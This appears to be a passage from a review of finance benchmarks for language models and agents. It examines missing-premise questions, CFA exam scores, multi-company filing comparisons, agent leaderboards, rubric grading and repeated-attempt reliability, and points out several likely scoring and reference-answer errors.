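A model gets a revised question right by guessing the premise that the researchers removed. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that accuracy on these questions is not a reliable guide to reasoning. GPT-5.1-mini scored 80.6% on the original English questions and 89.0% on the revised ones, but the higher score doesn't mean it noticed that anything was missing.

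The third form comes closer to testing this. GPT-5.1-mini's score fell to 68.2% in English, and from 68.5% to 30.6% in Chinese. But "none of the above" means that every listed answer is wrong, not that the question lacks the information needed to choose one. One example asks how far a bond's yield will fall. GPT-5.1-mini wrote that it couldn't answer, then chose 20 basis points (0.2 percentage points) anyway. It had apparently noticed the problem, but its answer gets the same score as a confident guess.

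For eight of the models, *RealFin* also reports how often the explanation named the missing premise. This is a much better measure, and Fin-R1 did best on it. In English, it correctly chose "none of the above" 84.5% of the time and named the missing premise 42.5% of the time. XuanYuan3-70B, another specialised model, chose the right option about as often (84.7%) but named the premise only 8.4% of the time. Without a score for Fin-R1's base model, however, the result doesn't show that financial training helped.

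Some of the revised questions don't seem to be missing any information. One asks what a partnership needs for only the partners to be taxed on its profits, and the expected answer is tax at the level of the individual partner. A model can't name a missing premise if there isn't one, so the explanation scores may be too low.

### Scores that are hard to believe

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 8.9% of the original Chinese questions correctly and 67.4% of the revised ones. Fin-R1 went from 7.6% to 73.1%, and DianJin-R1 from 13.8% to 77.7%. Removing necessary information is very unlikely to have made the exam so much easier.

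*RealFin* describes this as a conceptual weakness in the models, but the scores suggest a problem with how the researchers ran or scored them. All seven models that the researchers ran on their own hardware scored below 14% on the Chinese originals, while all seven that they reached through companies' online interfaces scored between 69% and 81%. The first group includes models trained for Chinese finance. One of them, XuanYuan3-70B, scored 11.2% here but 55% on the academic questions in the Chinese FinEval benchmark.

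One possible cause is the limit of 1,024 tokens on the locally run models. Another is the prompt, which required strict JSON, a machine-readable format. The model had to write its reason before its answer, so if it reached the limit too early, the answer would be missing. But the same limit and format applied to the revised Chinese questions and the English ones, on which most of these models did far better. The paper estimates that strict JSON lowers accuracy by only 3% to 4%.

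The appendix and the main results give GPT-OSS-20B different scores on the same Chinese tests. The appendix reports 12.0% on the original questions and 77.6% on the revised ones, which match 27 correct answers out of 225 and 118 out of 152. The main results match the same numbers of correct answers, but out of 304 and 175. The appendix therefore seems to leave out 79 original and 23 revised questions, presumably because the program couldn't read the model's answers to them.

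Even if all 79 missing answers had been right, GPT-OSS-20B would have scored only 35% on the originals. The larger GPT-OSS-120B scored 10.5% in both places, so it apparently gave a readable answer to every question. Cut-off or badly formatted responses can explain only a small part of the low scores.

A scoring error seems more likely. Some of the Chinese questions have several correct options, and the model has to give all of them, for example "BCD". If the program that scored the locally run models kept only the first letter, it would mark every such answer wrong. This is a guess, and until someone checks it against the models' original responses, the Chinese scores of the locally run models are not usable evidence about financial reasoning.

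The English comparison also doesn't use the same questions with and without a premise. Its results cover about 366 original and 367 revised questions, fewer than the full dataset contains. The percentages work out to 179 simple calculations among the revised questions, compared with 30 among the originals. A model's score could rise or fall just because the mix of questions changed.

Some of the "none of the above" results may also be unreliable. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and DianJin-R1 each score exactly the same on this form as on the revised questions, in both languages. Six exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two forms have different correct answers. The researchers may have entered one set of results twice.

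### Tests that let a model decline or ask

*RealFin* would be easier to interpret if every question came in an answerable and an unanswerable version, and if the model could abstain in both. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark about Arctic science, works this way. One version of each question includes the right answer among the options, and the other replaces it with a wrong one. The evaluator can then count how often a model abstains unnecessarily and how often it picks a wrong answer instead of abstaining. A model that always abstained would get full marks on the unanswerable versions and none on the answerable ones.

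A test of whether models notice missing information does not have to be multiple choice. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also pairs answerable and unanswerable questions, and it accepts hedging, "I don't know" or a request for clarification.

When a financial question is ambiguous, a useful assistant would usually ask what the user means. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains 173 questions about company filings, each with two defensible answers, one based on a default reading and the other on the intended reading. When GPT-4o could search the filing but not ask questions, 37.0% of its answers matched the default reading and 12.1% matched the intended one. An ordinary benchmark with one correct answer per question could have reported 37.0% as the model's score.

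GPT-4o scored 93.1% when the researchers told it which reading they meant, but only 4.6% when it had to find out by asking a simulated user, although it asked something almost every time. Lack of financial knowledge therefore can't be the main problem. The best model on the full set scored 28.9% when it had to ask the simulated user.

The test may be harder than a real conversation because the simulated user could only reply "yes", "no" or "I don't know". People who took a sample of the test scored 30%. Some of the defaults are also odd. For a question about Meta's operating income, the benchmark treats the apps segment's $62.87 billion as the default answer and the company's total of $46.75 billion as the intended one, although most analysts would assume the total.

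Newer models can be better at noticing such gaps. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions about Indian mutual funds and a single, vaguely labelled figure that wasn't the one the user wanted. One question asked how much new money had flowed into a group of funds, but the data contained only a field called "growth". GPT-4.1 reported that number as the inflow, but it was the change in the funds' total assets, which was 2.9 times the true inflow.

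Seven of the eight models were wrong in 69% to 90% of their 126 answers. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong in 30%, and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question. These rates don't measure how often such errors happen in practice, because Yadav and colleagues designed the data to be ambiguous. A check that only compares an answer with its source would miss many of the errors, because the number in the answer does appear in the data.

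They also tried to prevent the errors by telling GPT-OSS-20B to compare what the question asked for with what each field measured. Its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but it asked the user a question in 33 cases, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data were clearly labelled and no question was needed, it still asked one in 21 of 53 cases.

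## Professional exams and analysts' tasks

Most questions in the tests covered so far would take an expert a few minutes. A professional exam takes hours and analysing a takeover can take days, so a high score on tests like these should be better evidence of competence. General models now pass the exams comfortably. They do much worse on tests modelled on an analyst's job, and the top models differ from test to test.

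### The three CFA levels

Level I of the CFA exam has separate multiple-choice questions on basic knowledge. At Level II, the multiple-choice questions come in groups, each about a case such as a company's accounts. Level III is mostly about managing portfolios, and candidates have to write many of their answers.

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, tested nine general models on 980 questions from eight mock exams. The table shows the percentage scores of eight of the models when prompted to reason step by step.

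| Model | Level I | Level II | Level III, multiple choice | Level III, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.9 | 65.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 73.9 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.8 | 89.8 | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.9 | 86.4 | 78.0 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 75.0 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 92.6 | 86.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 97.0 | 92.0 | 80.3 | 92.0 |

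All of these models except GPT-4 passed all three levels. GPT-4 averaged 62% at Level III, one point below the pass mark Patel and colleagues used, which is an estimate from an exam-preparation website. The newest model in the table dates from November 2025. Scores at Levels I and II now do little to distinguish leading models.

Calculation is no longer the main difficulty. The six newest models all answered Level II's 12 quantitative methods questions correctly. Ethics was harder, and Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each got 11 of 24 questions wrong.

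Scores also depend on which mock exam a researcher uses. GPT-4o scored 73.9% at Level II here but 59.6% in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025).

Patel and colleagues took the Level I and II questions from the CFA Institute's official practice packs. The Level III questions came from AnalystPrep, an exam-preparation company, and may differ from those on the real exam. All the material is behind a paywall, so models are less likely to have trained on it, but they may still have trained on paraphrases.

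### How a model graded the essays

OpenAI's o4-mini graded the written answers in whole points, using the case, a reference answer and a marking scheme. Patel and colleagues warn that model graders tend to give longer answers higher marks. This tendency may explain part of Gemini 3.0 Pro's gain on written questions, from 86.6% to 92.0%, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Its multiple-choice scores fell slightly with the same change.

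*Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models on CFA Level III. A CFA expert graded some of the essays in addition to the automated grader. Leading models still passed under the expert's grading, so their passes don't seem to depend on lenient automated grading.

The reference answers can be a bigger problem than the grader. One question asks for the carried interest on a private equity fund, which is the manager's share of any profit above a minimum return. Investors put in $200 million, and the fund returns $500 million over ten years. The manager gets 20% of the profit above a minimum return of 8% a year, not compounded. The minimum return is 8% × $200 million × 10 years = $160 million.

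The reference answer uses a total return of $240 million and a minimum return of $160 million, which gives carried interest of 20% × (240 − 160) = $16 million. But the figures in the question give a profit of $300 million, or $260 million after management fees, and nothing in the published version explains the $240 million. With $260 million, the answer would be $20 million. GPT-5 started from $260 million but reduced the minimum return to $100 million because the fund pays back some money after five years. It answered $32 million and got one point out of three. GPT-5 may well deserve to lose points, but the reference answer also looks wrong.

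### Why a pass is still an end-task score

Each exam question supplies the facts the candidate needs and has a known answer. The candidate doesn't have to search a filing, choose between two versions of a figure or notice that a document is missing. A person who passes has usually picked up some of these skills while studying, so employers can reasonably infer more from the result than the exam tests directly. That inference is much weaker for a model, because it may have learned mainly from exam material, as Llama-Fin did before it gained 20 points on the hard CFA questions.

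In accounting, too, models do better on exams than on routine work. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that models do well on the exam for US public accountants. They gave eleven frontier models routine audit work, such as checking recorded sales against invoices and shipping records. The best model failed 31% of its attempts.

Patel and colleagues tested no specialised models. On the exam questions in *RealFin*, financial models did worst overall, although the Chinese scores are unreliable.

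### Comparing companies and years

Analysts often compare several firms or follow one firm over time. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests both tasks with 7,500 questions drawn from 2,472 US regulatory filings by 43 companies. A third of the questions are about a single passage, a third about several companies, and a third about one company in different years. In the main experiment, the models received the right passages and did not have to find them. The table shows the percentage of answers that were fully correct.

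| Model | One passage | Several companies | Several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4 | 82.7 | 85.9 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0 | 43.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 28.9 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.4 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Fin-o1-14B (financial) | 30.7 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Fin-R1 (financial) | 57.5 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Average of all 17 models | 28.8 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

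Fin-R1, with 7 billion parameters, had the best score of any model on single passages but almost completely failed to compare companies. Jiang and colleagues blame financial training that uses one document at a time. This is doubtful because two general models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, did just as badly on comparisons. Fin-R1 beat Qwen3-8B on all three kinds of question. A comparison question comes with almost six passages on average, or about 15,000 words, so small models may be bad at using that much text. Fin-R1's base model was not tested, so the effect of its financial training is unknown.

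An answer that leaves out key information doesn't count as correct, even if everything in it is true. On single-passage questions, 41% of GPT-5's answers were incomplete and 15% contained factual errors. DeepSeek-V3.2, which generated the questions, got 20% of the single-passage ones fully right. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B, so each model helped grade its own answers.

When comparing companies, models often mixed up the firms or drew conclusions that the passages didn't support. One model credited one company, Cadiz, with another's improvement in cash. On questions about several years, the most common error was misunderstanding the request, at 35% of the total. Models summarised each year separately when the question asked for the trend. They also put figures in the wrong year, and in one case a model swapped two years and reported that a share of revenue had risen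 when it had fallen from 70% to 65%.

Scores fell further when a search program had to find the passages. On 500 sampled questions of each type, GPT-5's best results were 26% for questions about single passages, 11% for comparisons between companies and 19% for comparisons across years. For three-quarters of the company comparisons, the search returned none of the right passages, so better reasoning could not have helped much.

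### Agents that search and calculate

An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. In *Finance Agent Benchmark*, Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu (2025) gave agents web search and access to US company filings, then asked them 537 questions written by finance professionals. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 46.8% correctly at a cost of $3.79 per question. The experts needed about 17 minutes per question, at an estimated cost of $25.66.

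The company Vals AI has since released a harder version of the test, *Finance Agent v2* (June 2026), which has 927 questions and adds a calculator and share-price data to the tools. Three judge models grade each answer against a list of weighted checks. An answer that fails a check marked as a "dealbreaker" scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the checks it passes.

The best model scored 58% under these rules, but no model passed every check on more than 46% of the questions. The average does not show the large differences between types of work. The best scores were above 70% for earnings analysis but only 23% for financial modelling and for comparing past takeovers.

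One published example shows how a reasonable answer can fail a check. The question was whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to its customers in 2020 or 2025, and the expected answer was no for both years. The model's answer was that Centene owed nothing if its business counted as a single plan, but that insurers owe rebates plan by plan. It cited $87.5 million that a Centene subsidiary paid to customers in Missouri in 2025. The answer failed two checks and scored 60, although it was better than the reference if that payment is real.

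Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on the latest version of the benchmark in November 2026, with a score of 69.5%. Each question took the model three and a half minutes and cost $4.83. The top score is higher than in June, but Vals AI changed the version number between the two dates, so some of the increase may not reflect progress.

### A rubric, line by line

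For *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), 52 finance professionals wrote 928 questions and a rubric for each, listing what a good answer must contain and the points for each item. Each item had to be a yes-or-no check of a single fact or step that a grader could judge without reading the other items. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and two judge models then applied it to the agent's working and answer.

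One question asks how much the annual recurring revenue of Udemy's business division would grow in a year. The agent has to assume that existing customers renew at the rate reported for large customers, and that new customers add $25 million. The rubric has nine lines:

| What the agent has to do | Points |
|---|---|
| Find current recurring revenue of $527.20 million | 1 |
| Find the large-customer renewal rate of 97% | 3 |
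| Multiply the two | 2 |
| Get retained revenue of $511.38 million | 5 |
| Use $25 million for new customers | 1 |
| Add this to retained revenue | 2 |
| Get $536.38 million | 5 |
| Get an increase of $9.18 million | 1 |
| Answer 1.74% | 10 |

These points add up to 30, although Wang and colleagues give the total as 32. An agent that makes its only mistake in the last division gets 20 of the 30, while one that picks the wrong renewal rate but makes no other mistakes gets only 4, because every later figure is wrong as well.

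The best agent earned 58.8% of the points. This figure probably understates how well agents would do on an ordinary day's work, since the questions were chosen because existing agents failed them.

### Twenty-seven hours of work

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) has the longest tasks. Each of its 21 tasks takes a professional about 27 hours and comes with a folder of about 19 files, some of which contradict each other. The rubrics average 84 lines and cover the result, the use of evidence and the quality of the decisions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 57.6%, but with so few tasks its lead over the next three models could be due to chance.

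Agents often did the right calculation with the wrong input. In a lending task, for example, they used the correct method to calculate how much a company could borrow, but applied it to the wrong measure of its earnings. They also found important facts but didn't use them. In one acquisition, the buyer could choose the closing date, and a later date would have cut the price by $1.25 million. Several agents noticed that the buyer could choose, but every attempt by a frontier model missed the saving.

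The table compares these results with Vals AI's November leaderboard. Scores are in per cent, and costs are per question or per task.

| Model | Finance Agent | Cost | DeepFinance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.4 | $7.82 | 57.6 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.9 | $8.91 | 54.8 | $8.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.8 | $1.63 | 54.3 | $1.17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.7 | $4.32 | 41.4 | $2.84 |
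| Inkling 2 Small | 67.5 | $0.18 | 29.8 | $0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.4 | $0.37 | 27.3 | $0.13 |

Inkling 2 Small, a cheap model from Thinking Machines, beats GPT-6 Astra by 7 points on the first test and trails it by 28 on the second. A bank that needed help with acquisitions would be disappointed if it chose Inkling for its Finance Agent score. Two likely reasons for the difference are the length of the tasks and the software around the model. Vals AI gives every model the same tools, while Hahn and colleagues mostly used each company's own. Vals AI also licenses 450 similar questions to anyone, so some developers may have practised on them, though there is no direct evidence of this.

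### Specialised systems on the harder tests

DeepFinance includes no specialised models, and none is near the top of Vals AI's leaderboard. The best result for a specialised product comes from *FrontierFinance*, a test by Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) at Samaya AI. It has 220 research questions, with an average of 52 rubric lines each. Samaya's own finance system scored 56.0%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 49.2%, and cost less than half as much to run.

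This compares whole systems, including their search tools, so it doesn't show that financial training made a better model. Samaya also wrote the questions and kept about 4,300 others from the same process for internal development, so it may have tuned its system extensively for this kind of task.

Ant Group released a newer specialised model, Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, in September 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ant Group's Free Finance AI Model Lands on the Efficiency Frontier* (2026) quotes the model's score of 24 on Artificial Analysis' index for finance and accounting, but gives none for its base model.

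### Right once and right every time

An agent that passes a task today may fail the same task tomorrow. For a firm that runs the task every week, the chance of passing several times in a row matters more than the chance of passing once. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate of its chance of passing k attempts in a row is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from c. An agent that passes six of eight attempts has a pass^1 of 75%, a pass^2 of 15/28 (about 54%) and a pass^8 of zero.

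Huang and colleagues ran each of their 45 main audit tasks eight times. The best model passed 249 of 360 attempts (69.2%), but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 tasks (44.4%). If every task had been equally hard, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of them (0.692⁸). On the other 25 tasks, it passed 89 of 200 attempts. Work that passes may still contain errors, because the graders check only about ten points in each spreadsheet.

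The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. *Bank-World* (2026) reports eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks:

| Model | Never passed | Passed 1 to 7 times | Passed all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 6 | 19 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 8 | 11 | 6 |

Gemini passed 19 tasks at least once, compared with 17 for Opus, but it passed none of them every time. Opus passed six tasks every time, so it would be the safer choice for work that nobody checks, at least on those six.

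Average scores can hide inconsistent answers. *QuantEval* (2026) repeated its financial question-answering test three times with three commercial models, and their scores varied by less than one percentage point. But similar totals don't mean that a model got the same questions right each time. Vals AI also runs each model three times but publishes the average, so a buyer can't tell from the leaderboard whether a model that scores 69% would get the same questions right again.
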